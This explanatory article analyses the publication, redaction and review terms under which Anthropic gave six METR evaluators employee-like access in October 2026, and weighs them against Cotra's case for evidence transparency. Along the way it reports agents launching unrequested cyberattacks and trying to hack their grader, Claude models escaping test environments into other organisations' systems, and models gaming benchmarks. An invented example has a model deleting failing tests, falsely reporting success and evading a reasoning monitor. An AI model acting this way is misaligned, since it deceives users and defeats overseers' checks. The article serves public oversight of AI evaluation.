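# Publication independence terms in Anthropic's October 2026 METR access arrangement

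## METR, Anthropic and the October 2026 access arrangement

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, announced that it had started giving METR staff access to its internal systems similar to that of its own employees. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models (the most capable at a given time) and the risks they pose. Six METR employees received access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish what it finds and Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance. METR may tell readers whether Anthropic used that power and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material.

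Much of the evidence about how dangerous a new model might be is held by the company that built it, in unreleased models, training records and internal measurements. The public cannot inspect this evidence, and the company has reasons of varying merit for keeping it private. The arrangement is an attempt to address this problem. An evaluator with access can examine the evidence on the public's behalf, but what the public learns then depends on what the evaluator is free to publish.

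### The company and the evaluator

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the thinking behind it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that if one company builds powerful AI carefully and still succeeds, competitors will copy its safety practices because job candidates and customers reward them. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concedes that it works best for the leading company and that this company's lead also speeds up the whole field.

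Leading the AI race is also worth a lot of money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A published finding that one of its models is dangerous could cost such a company a good deal, so it matters in practice who controls publication.

METR studies AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with some autonomy, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its early work measured what agents could do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Donations fund most of this work. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees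 of frontier AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering.

By October 2026, METR had piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the risks of its own models. It exists in a public version and a fuller private one. In one section of the February 2026 edition, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. (The worry is that AI able to do AI research could improve its successors faster than people can understand or control them.) METR (2026) reviewed that section and then updated the review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make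 to the public text. Its evidence, as listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included five passages that are missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the August 2026 edition, too, Anthropic gave METR the private version, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records. (METR has published a *Frontier Risk Report* of its own, which is a different document despite the name.)

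### Why a company would let outsiders in

Anthropic gave its reasons for the arrangement in its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says that more powerful models need stronger safeguards and harder risk assessments, and that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions about them. But it will not publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and compute (the processing power used to build and run models). The evaluators are meant to address this by reviewing the confidential material and giving the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a frontier company's systems and the company's own.

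These two grounds for secrecy are not equally strong. Few people would want METR to publish information that helps a terrorist make a weapon. Competitors could use a figure showing how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but that figure might also be some of the best evidence available on how quickly AI is improving. Anthropic can reply that helping other developers go faster is itself a safety problem. That argument has some merit, though it also serves Anthropic's interest in staying ahead.

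METR has its own reason to want more than a model to test. In June 2026, it did a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers. METR wanted to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's ability but could not. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, but it solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based its overall assessment partly on trends from earlier models and a "small amount" of additional evidence from Anthropic.

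This seems to me the better argument for inside access.

When a model passes most of an evaluator's tests, only the company has the remaining evidence, which covers how it trained the model, what its staff have seen the model do, and how much of their work the model now does.

### From the September essay to the October announcement

Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators dates from September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing the rate at which companies improve the capabilities of AI models. Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" scoring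 their performance. The incident did minimal economic damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage and might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

The first step in the essay's three-step plan is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes and finished models. (Alignment here means how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) The second and third steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, need other parties to agree. Anthropic committed unilaterally to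 the first step, which needs no such agreement, with METR named as an example of a suitable evaluator. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a promise to go slowly is worth little if outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping it. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. That objection also applies here, because a company that volunteers for scrutiny gets to write the first draft of the terms.

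Anthropic's announcement cites a second commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump published it with the signatures of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" in the title is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

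- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed

Only the third layer bears on METR, and it is a much looser commitment than the one in Amodei's essay. Mascellino's summary mentions no requirement for employee-like access or for the auditor to publish anything, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord helps explain why every signatory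 had some kind of outside evaluator on its agenda that autumn, but the specific form of METR's access comes from the essay.

Recent incidents were adding pressure. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) places the October announcement in the context of AI agents acting outside their instructions, with a new incident every week or two since late August. Anthropic itself had reported four cases in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

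### What the six evaluators received

Anthropic gave the METR team company hardware and a workspace in its offices. The team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with the team.

That last item may matter as much as the hardware. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, it worked from documents Anthropic provided and answers to the questions METR had thought to ask. Someone who works in the building with a company laptop can come across things nobody thought to provide, and can question the researcher who ran an experiment. METR had been given fairly deep access before in one respect. For the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models. But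 that exercise covered a four-week window, while Amodei committed to ongoing access. "Employee-like" access is still limited, since it is comparable to what risk assessment staff have, not to what everyone at Anthropic has.

A good evaluation requires more than access. On the day of the announcement, Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models, told a conference that reviewers also need expertise suited to the systems they assess, EconoTimes reported. Solaiman added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Testing only the model can also miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

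Anthropic's list of what evaluators need begins with expertise, then independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic proposed similar rules for the whole industry. The Decoder reported that these would require frontier developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. No such system exists yet, and in October Anthropic chose its evaluators itself. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. By 15 December 2026 it aims to propose ways for governments to back embedded evaluators, covering who pays for them, what they can see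 and how they stay independent.

### Veto, redaction and review

Three powers over a report are easy to confuse. Suppose METR concludes in a draft report that a new Claude model is speeding up AI research to a worrying degree, and cites the amount of compute Anthropic used for a particular experiment.

Anthropic says it does not have a veto, which would let it block a report entirely or allow publication only if a worrying conclusion were removed.

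A redaction removes particular information before publication. Anthropic could require METR to remove the compute figure if Anthropic decides that it falls into one of the agreed categories. The conclusion would stay, but with less evidence to support it, and how much less can vary a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative.

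In pre-publication review, the company reads the draft before release. Anthropic might notice, for example, that METR has the date of the experiment wrong and ask for a correction. Such review is ordinary and mostly harmless, and redaction is hardly possible without it, because a company cannot ask for the removal of something it has not seen. But companies also review drafts to approve them. If METR needed Anthropic's approval to publish, Anthropic would effectively have a veto, even if the agreement called it something else.

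## The right to publish without Anthropic's approval

Anthropic promised in its October announcement that "METR will publish the results of its risk assessments." EconoTimes reported that Anthropic cannot veto the findings. So METR does not need Anthropic's permission to release a report, though it still has to accept redactions.

### What the promise covers

"Will publish" is stronger than "may publish", the wording EconoTimes used. If METR finished an assessment and published nothing, readers would have good reason to ask why. But the sentence sets no deadline, so a report published a year after the release of the model it describes would satisfy it.

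"Results" is harder to define. A risk assessment has an overall conclusion (say, that the risk of catastrophe from a model is low), intermediate findings that support it (say, that the model now does most of the coding on a particular research team), and the raw evidence for those findings. Anthropic clearly means more than the overall conclusion, since it also says that evaluators will share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". The intermediate findings are hard to classify because a finding about what goes on inside a company is usually also non-public information about that company. The same sentence in a draft can therefore be both a result that METR may publish and information that Anthropic may remove.

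EconoTimes reports that Anthropic keeps the authority to require redactions of "certain sensitive findings", and later in the same article that Anthropic cannot veto the findings. Both can be true if Anthropic removes only details from within a finding, but removing an entire intermediate finding has the same effect on that finding as a veto. METR's November statement that it could freely share its "highest-level conclusions" does not cover intermediate findings.

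Some fairly specific results did become public. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, quoted METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The quote appeared in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. Competitors would like to know this figure because it describes the company's pace of research.

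It is also unclear which work counts as a risk assessment. The job Amodei described in September also included checking safety commitments and reporting incidents, though he did not say in that passage to whom evaluators would report them. If a METR employee learned that an AI agent had escaped a test environment, or that a team had skipped a safeguard Anthropic publicly promised to use, Anthropic's sentence about risk assessments would not clearly entitle METR to publish a short note about it.

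METR's own methods close part of this gap. On its risk assessment page, METR recommends studying three subjects:

- alignment, which includes analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment
- control, meaning whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them
- AI R&D acceleration, meaning how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company

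An escaped agent would fall under the first of these and a skipped safeguard quite possibly under the second, so METR could publish both in a full assessment. That helps less when the news is urgent, because a full assessment takes time to write, and it doesn't help with a broken promise that has little to do with loss of control.

Journalists outside the English-speaking press described the scope differently. Boero (2026) wrote in the French article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR could publish its conclusions on the safety of Claude without a veto. 春夏冬 (2026) wrote in the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic holds no veto over the publication of risk analyses. The Japanese version is closer to what Anthropic promised. Neither version clearly covers findings about Anthropic's conduct rather than its models.

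### METR's own principles

On 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR set out its "current principles" for risk assessment work with AI companies. It has also drawn up a proposal for how developers could work with it to produce and share evidence. The proposal starts from what the public needs to know about AI development inside companies, while Anthropic starts from what it cannot share and brings in evaluators to make up for that. The two approaches lead to much the same arrangement, but they conflict when evidence is both important and commercially valuable.

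METR and Anthropic agree that a report should state its limits. In both of its November reports on Anthropic, METR cites the October principles as the basis for its comments on redactions. METR also commits to disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest it has been unable to mitigate.

METR's principles are rules that METR sets for itself. It can turn down work that would break them, but the principles alone cannot give it a right against Anthropic. When METR says that "per" its approach it "had the right" to disclose redactions, that right must come from Anthropic having agreed to it. The announcement is a public statement of what Anthropic has accepted from METR, and it binds no other developer.

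Publishing general principles is still useful to METR. If another company asked for the power to approve reports, METR could point to its published position, and outsiders could notice if METR agreed anyway. This works only as long as the principles don't change. METR can revise them, and the word "current" suggests that it expects to.

### From draft to release

METR's two November reports give enough detail to reconstruct most of the steps a report goes through before publication. The imagined draft about a worrying speed-up in AI research, which includes a compute figure for one experiment, again serves as the example.

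METR's staff first collect and interpret the evidence, and they appear to discuss it with Anthropic's researchers. METR wrote of its acceleration assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. METR could hardly have known this about Anthropic's researchers without talking to them. In the imagined case, someone at Anthropic might say that the experiment was a one-off and that METR is reading too much into it. METR can accept or reject that argument.

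METR writes the draft, and Anthropic checks it for information it wants removed. For both November reports, METR described Anthropic's right to have information removed as covering "any non-public information" in the post, which sounds much broader than a list of categories fixed in advance. If Anthropic asks METR to remove a compute figure, METR has to comply, but it can refuse a request to replace "worrying" with a milder word.

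METR then has to tell readers what is missing. In the acceleration assessment, it did this with descriptions in the text and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove. Because the descriptions could also reveal that information, Anthropic probably read them too. If so, the draft went to Anthropic at least twice.

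Finally, METR publishes the report on its own website. It released both reports on 5 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. One of them assessed the state of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic in October. The two organisations had to go through it line by line, yet the whole process, including redactions, was finished within five days of the end of that month.

### Is there an editorial check?

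Calling Anthropic's reading of the draft an "editorial check" leaves unclear whether Anthropic approves the text, corrects facts or only looks for things to redact.

METR's account of the terms gives no sign that Anthropic had to approve its reports. The redaction summaries at the top of the November reports mention only one right Anthropic has over the text, the right to redact. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR noted that some of its older arrangements had required it to submit reports for "review and approval", and counted the absence of an approval right in its early 2026 pilot as a meaningful improvement. METR wrote elsewhere that companies in the pilot could approve the disclosure of non-public evidence "but had no editorial control". That quote is not about the October terms, but it would be odd for METR to accept a weaker position a few months later, with far more access, and leave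 it out of its summaries. EconoTimes also mentioned no editorial check.

Anthropic's role in correcting facts is less clear. METR's summaries give Anthropic no formal right to do so, but its staff would probably point out an error they spotted in a draft. A correction can also turn into an argument about interpretation. If Anthropic says a chart shows 40 runs, not 400, it is correcting a fact. If it says METR has misread the chart, that may be a correction or lobbying, and METR will sometimes struggle to tell which when the evidence has several plausible readings. Anthropic therefore most likely carries out a redaction review, with some informal correction and discussion.

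METR's published conclusions are better evidence of its independence than anyone's description of the process. In its review of the August Risk Report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but also wrote that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. A company with the power to approve the text would have had an obvious reason to remove the second statement, which appears in the first lines of the executive summary.

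The acceleration assessment is weaker evidence that Anthropic will keep its promise not to block reports, because White said that the company broadly agrees with the assessment's conclusions. Neither report tested the promise as severely as one concluding, for example, that Anthropic should not release a model it was about to launch.

### What the contract might say

The contract between Anthropic and METR does not appear to be public. Outsiders know its terms from Anthropic's announcement, METR's summaries and press reports. These short descriptions leave open several points that a contract would normally settle.

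Deadlines are probably the most important terms. If METR's draft warns against releasing a new model, Anthropic cannot veto the warning, but without a deadline for requesting redactions, it could release the model before the warning is published. It could also hold up the whole report by not finishing its review. If Anthropic had, for instance, ten working days to request redactions and let them pass, METR could publish the draft as it stands. METR's redaction summaries give no time limit. The speed of the November reports suggests that delay was not a problem then, but it doesn't show that METR could have insisted on that speed.

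Anthropic decides whether information falls into a redaction category. It is also unclear whether METR can appeal those decisions to anyone, such as an outside arbitrator or a senior person at Anthropic who is not on the team that asked for the redaction. If METR cannot appeal, the categories limit what Anthropic can redact only to the extent that Anthropic interprets them narrowly.

It is also unclear how long the terms last. Amodei promised ongoing access, but METR's summaries describe Anthropic's redaction right "as part of this assessment", which leaves open whether the two sides agree new terms for each assessment. Before Anthropic announced any terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This raises the question of whether METR's right to publish outlasts its access. If Anthropic ended the arrangement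 halfway through an assessment, METR might be free to publish what it had already found, allowed only to say that the arrangement was over, or barred from saying anything. METR could still test Anthropic's released models from the outside, as it has done with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the developer's involvement, but it could not recreate internal evidence that way.

METR's best protection against interference may be practical rather than legal. It controls its own website, and it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, so Anthropic has no fee to withhold. If Anthropic tried to block a report, METR could say so publicly, and Anthropic would look very bad after its announcement. METR's own risks are probably more formal. Its staff presumably owe Anthropic confidentiality, as almost anyone with a company laptop would, and METR could be taken to court for publishing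 a passage that Anthropic had ordered removed. If that is right, Anthropic would mainly risk its reputation by breaching the terms, whereas METR might face damages and lose access, which gives it a reason to be cautious in borderline cases.

A right to publish is also different from a right to inform a government privately. METR is partnering with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, either of which might be able to handle evidence that Anthropic does not want its competitors to see. The public descriptions of the terms do not establish whether METR may show either body an unredacted draft. Anthropic has refused to give the House of Commons committee the unredacted acceleration assessment, so METR could not safely assume it has permission.

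## What Anthropic may remove, and what METR may say about it

Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories defined in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the announcement, gives three examples: customer data, anything under attorney-client privilege, and information about the architecture of Anthropic's models. The full list may be longer. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

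### Customer data, legal advice and architecture

Customer data most obviously includes what customers type into Claude, the files they give it, its replies, and records of who the customers are. Keeping this data secret mainly protects the customers. A hospital that uses Claude has not agreed to let an evaluator publish its documents, and Anthropic's contracts probably forbid publishing them. Anthropic shares its customers' interest in secrecy, since few businesses would keep using a model if their logs might appear in a report.

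How much evidence about risk Anthropic could remove under this category depends on what METR is studying. AI R&D acceleration happens inside Anthropic and barely involves customers. For alignment, customer sessions could contain some of the best evidence available, because there are many of them and nobody designed them as tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. If METR found a log in which Claude lied to a customer about its work, that log might be better evidence than most test results, and Anthropic would have a good reason to remove it.

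When Anthropic removes a log, METR could often publish statistics instead. In a separate pilot that included METR, Anthropic let outside researchers study how people use Claude without giving them raw conversations. All the raw data stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company. But it is unclear whether "customer data" in the October terms means only material that could identify a customer or also includes totals across thousands of sessions. If it includes totals, Anthropic could remove the statistics as well as the log.

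The category also leaves out some victims who would want the same protection. Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and those organisations' data is not customer data unless they were also customers.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court when their purpose is legal advice. A memo from Anthropic's lawyers on whether the company must report an incident to a regulator would normally qualify. This secrecy protects Anthropic, and the usual public-interest argument for it is that people who can speak frankly to their lawyers get better advice and are more likely to obey the law.

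A client who shows legally privileged material to an outsider can lose the privilege, and opponents in a lawsuit may then be able to obtain the material. Anthropic might therefore not let METR see such material at all, in which case METR might have no redaction to tell readers about.

Privilege normally covers what the client and lawyer said to each other, not the underlying facts. If an AI agent escaped onto the internet, that fact does not become privileged because an engineer later told a lawyer about it. On this reading, METR could still describe the incident, but not the lawyer's opinion of it. The two can be harder to separate in practice, because companies often ask lawyers to run the investigation of a serious incident, and the interviews, timeline and analysis of causes may then all be in documents that the company treats as privileged. If METR had learned the facts only from those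 documents, it might have to establish them again from system logs before it could safely publish them.

This category hardly matters for measuring what a model can do, but it matters more for assessing incidents and broken promises. METR's remit seems to include both, since Сизов reports that METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

A model's architecture is the design of its neural network, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and whether all or only part of the network processes each piece of text. The term does not usually include the training data or the amount of compute. Keeping the architecture secret protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

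Most architectural details, such as the number of layers, have little bearing on risk, but some matter a great deal. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor that text for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, this monitoring would work less well. That change would be one of the most important facts in a report on whether Anthropic can control its agents.

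Architecture can also explain a jump in ability. If a new model is far better than its predecessor, the gain might come from a one-off design change or from AI systems doing more of the research. The second explanation is more worrying because better models could then speed up the research further. If Anthropic redacted the design change, readers would have a hard time telling which explanation was right. Redacting architecture details could therefore remove more evidence about risk than redacting any other category Anthropic has named.

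### Confidential information

None of these categories clearly lets Anthropic remove instructions that help someone make a weapon, or information about compute or training. Yet Anthropic's first reason for not publishing everything relevant to safety is the danger from malicious actors, and it gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Anthropic presumably had these reasons in mind when it agreed to the terms, so the full list probably contains more categories.

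The list would not be narrow if it included confidential information in general, however specific its other entries were. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is confidential until somebody publishes it, so that category is much broader than privacy or misuse. The terms of the usage-data pilot included it, letting Anthropic review the researchers' work for user privacy, for information that could help people violate its usage policies, for accuracy, and for "Anthropic's confidential information".

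Anthropic's explanation of the November redactions suggests something this broad. White wrote that the redactions removed confidential information that was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, while METR described a right to redact "any non-public information". Neither description is limited to customers, legal advice or architecture. The two organisations may have agreed on a broader right for those assessments than Anthropic had announced, or one of the unnamed categories may cover commercially sensitive research, which would be a large share of what METR went to Anthropic to study.

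Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the full list with a definition of each category. This probably wouldn't give away any secrets, since a competitor couldn't learn anything about a particular architecture from a category like "information about model architecture".

### Who decides what falls into a category

METR and Anthropic are unlikely to disagree about whether a sentence that names a customer contains customer data. Privilege is harder to settle because it is a legal question, and METR's researchers are poorly placed to argue it with Anthropic's lawyers. Architecture is probably the hardest category. For example, "The model does some of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read" describes how the model works but is also a safety finding, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to treat it as architecture.

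METR can object to redactions. In its early 2026 pilot with four developers, it objected to some, although it set a "relatively high bar" for doing so. If Anthropic rejected an objection, METR might have nobody to appeal to.

American courts handle a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit withholds a document as privileged. The party generally has to describe the document well enough for the other side to challenge the claim, without revealing the privileged part. A judge can then read the document in private and rule on the challenge. METR's public descriptions of redactions serve roughly the same purpose as the party's description, but the October terms, as far as anyone has described them, don't give an independent party the power to review the redacted material and rule on a dispute.

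Anthropic and METR could have disputed paragraphs reviewed without going to court. They could name a technical expert with no stake in either organisation, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and read only those paragraphs. Anthropic might object that this adds another person who knows its secrets. That risk is real but small, since the company has just given six outsiders laptops and access to its internal tools.

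### Describing what is missing

METR can say that Anthropic removed something, that a finding depends on what was removed, and whether the removal was justified. In its November redaction summaries, METR mentions its right to say the first two. The right to say whether a redaction was justified comes from Anthropic's announcement, as Сизов reports it, and is the most valuable to METR because there may be no appeal. If METR loses a private argument with Anthropic, it can still say publicly that it thinks Anthropic was wrong. Journalists and legislators could then ask Anthropic about a dispute they would otherwise not have known about.

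"Justified" could mean either that a passage belongs to the category Anthropic cited or that publishing it would do more harm than good. METR might agree that a sentence is about architecture and still think the public needs to read it.

METR has judged redactions by both standards before. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five redactions. Without revealing the redacted text, METR said that one of the four passages Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It also suggested a more accurate label for a passage Anthropic had removed for public safety. Even so, METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

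The condition that METR must not reveal the removed information is reasonable, but it could take away much of METR's right to describe removals, because a description can reveal more than METR intends. In a February 2026 account of its confidentiality rules, METR warns its staff that even confirming it lacks access to something can reveal information by exclusion. A competitor's engineers would know where to look if METR said that Anthropic had removed a passage about architecture from a discussion of failed monitoring.

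The most useful thing METR could say about a redaction, and perhaps the most contentious, is that the removed evidence makes a model look more dangerous than the published evidence does. METR could argue that this only characterises the redaction, while Anthropic could argue that it reveals part of what the evidence showed. METR's position seems better, since "this made us more worried" gives a competitor almost nothing to use. But the public descriptions of the terms don't establish whether METR may say this, or who would decide.

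Readers also can't expect individual evaluators to describe the missing passages later. METR requires its staff to base comments on AI developers only on public information, and asks them to leave sweeping statements about what labs can do to official communications. A journalist who asks one of the six evaluators about a missing passage should learn no more than the report already disclosed, so the published description is probably all that outsiders will get.

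### An invented example

The following case is invented, including the company. METR is assessing an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic uses a monitor, a second AI system that reads what the model writes and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. METR's draft contains this paragraph:

> We think Anthropic's monitor would probably miss this model hiding a failure. On 3 September, while writing code for Harrow Payroll, the model deleted four tests that its code had failed and told the customer that every test had passed. The monitor raised no alarm. We believe this is because the monitor reads only what the model writes, and the model runs its internal state through the same layers up to 16 times before it writes a word.

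The opening sentence is METR's conclusion. The session with Harrow Payroll comes from a customer log, and the repeated use of the same layers is an architecture detail. If Anthropic interprets its categories narrowly, METR might publish this:

> We think Anthropic's monitor would probably miss this model hiding a failure. While writing code for a customer, the model deleted tests that its code had failed and told the customer that every test had passed. The monitor raised no alarm, we believe because the model does some of its reasoning in a form the monitor cannot read.

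Harrow Payroll has lost nothing, and competitors have learned much less about how the model works. Most readers would hardly miss what has gone. But Anthropic might instead decide that everything that happened in a customer's session is customer data and that any explanation based on the model's design is information about architecture:

> We think Anthropic's monitor would probably miss this model hiding a failure. [Customer data removed.] The monitor raised no alarm. [Information about model architecture removed.]

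The conclusion is worded identically in all three versions, and Anthropic has not vetoed anything. But a reader of the last version can no longer tell what the model did or why the monitor missed it.

METR could tell readers that Anthropic removed two passages and that the conclusion depends on both. It could say that removing the customer's name was justified but removing the description of the model's conduct was not. It could probably add that the first passage described a real session, not a test. It would have to be more careful about the second passage, because saying that the missing text explains why the monitor cannot see some of the model's reasoning would reveal most of what Anthropic removed.

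METR might be able to fill the first gap. It could invent a payroll company, give the model similar work, and publish the whole log if the model hid a failure again. That log would be somewhat weaker evidence, because the model might recognise the set-up as a test, but it would contain no customer data. METR could not replace the architecture detail this way, because any accurate account of how the model reasons would require the same redaction.

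Even in the most heavily redacted version, the label on the second redaction suggests that the monitor's failure is related to the model's design, so older models may not have the problem and small adjustments to the monitor may not fix it. If Anthropic later released the model, anyone could give it code with failing tests and see whether it reported the results honestly.

But outsiders could not run Anthropic's internal monitor or check whether METR had read the log correctly. For example, the customer might have told the model an hour earlier to delete those four tests because they were out of date. The model's report that every test had passed would then be true of the tests that remained. Only someone with the full log could spot this, so outsiders would have to rely on METR to have done so.

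### Cotra's case for public evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published about three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, argues that outside scientists should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, although they will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other people can form their own views, which she calls "evidence transparency".

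Cotra's argument starts from how little anyone knows about measuring the risk of losing control of AI. AI has no equivalent of the electrical code that makes a "passed" wiring inspection meaningful to a homeowner who never sees the inspector's notes. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to game the benchmarks. Most of their safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra concludes that before verification becomes the main job, evaluators and companies need to produce far more concrete evidence, which the industry could then use to develop shared standards.

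Publishing this evidence would help companies learn from one another. Competitors find it difficult, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, so public documents are the main way researchers at one company learn how another trains and monitors its models. Cotra, who often talks to such researchers, thinks existing documents lack the detail needed to be really useful.

It would also let scientists outside the companies help set standards. Like everyone else, they would suffer if AI escaped human control, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster. Cotra expects that standards would balance safety and speed very differently if these scientists had a say.

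Her remaining argument is that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated well. Publishing the evidence and methods exposes weak work and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. This applies directly to METR, because Anthropic chose it. Even when METR discloses that a conclusion depends on redacted evidence, readers can't use that evidence to judge METR's work.

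Cotra accepts that limited staff time and the need to protect intellectual property rule out perfect transparency. METR's report on the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which she worked on, included an appendix on its methods but not the team's prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That suggests judging Anthropic's redactions by whether a careful reader can still assess the evidence nearly as well as METR can. In the invented example, the lightly redacted paragraph comes fairly close to meeting that standard, while the heavily redacted one clearly fails.

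Anthropic's reasons for secrecy amount to a reply to Cotra, although it did not present them as one. The concern about malicious actors is easy to reconcile with Cotra's position, since outside scientists rarely need a working cyberattack to judge whether a model is dangerous. The commercial concern is much harder to reconcile, because Cotra wants AI companies to learn from what evaluators publish about their competitors, and Anthropic removes information to prevent its competitors from learning from it.

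Whether Anthropic and METR can both get most of what they want depends on how far knowledge about safety can be separated from knowledge about making models more capable. An account of how Anthropic monitors its agents could help a competitor control its own agents without making them much smarter. A new method for training models to do research would mostly help the competitor make its agents smarter. Evidence about AI R&D acceleration is hard to sort this way, because the public would want to know which research tasks AI has taken over and how much time this saves, and so would a competitor deciding what to automate next.

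Anthropic argues that helping other developers go faster is itself a safety problem, but this only justifies removing information that competitors don't already have and could use. Anthropic decides which information that is, though White accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and describes this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision does not necessarily favour secrecy. Bank supervisors keep much of what they find confidential, but they can order a bank to change its behaviour whether or not the public has seen the evidence. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. It has to persuade people, which is harder when they can't see the evidence.

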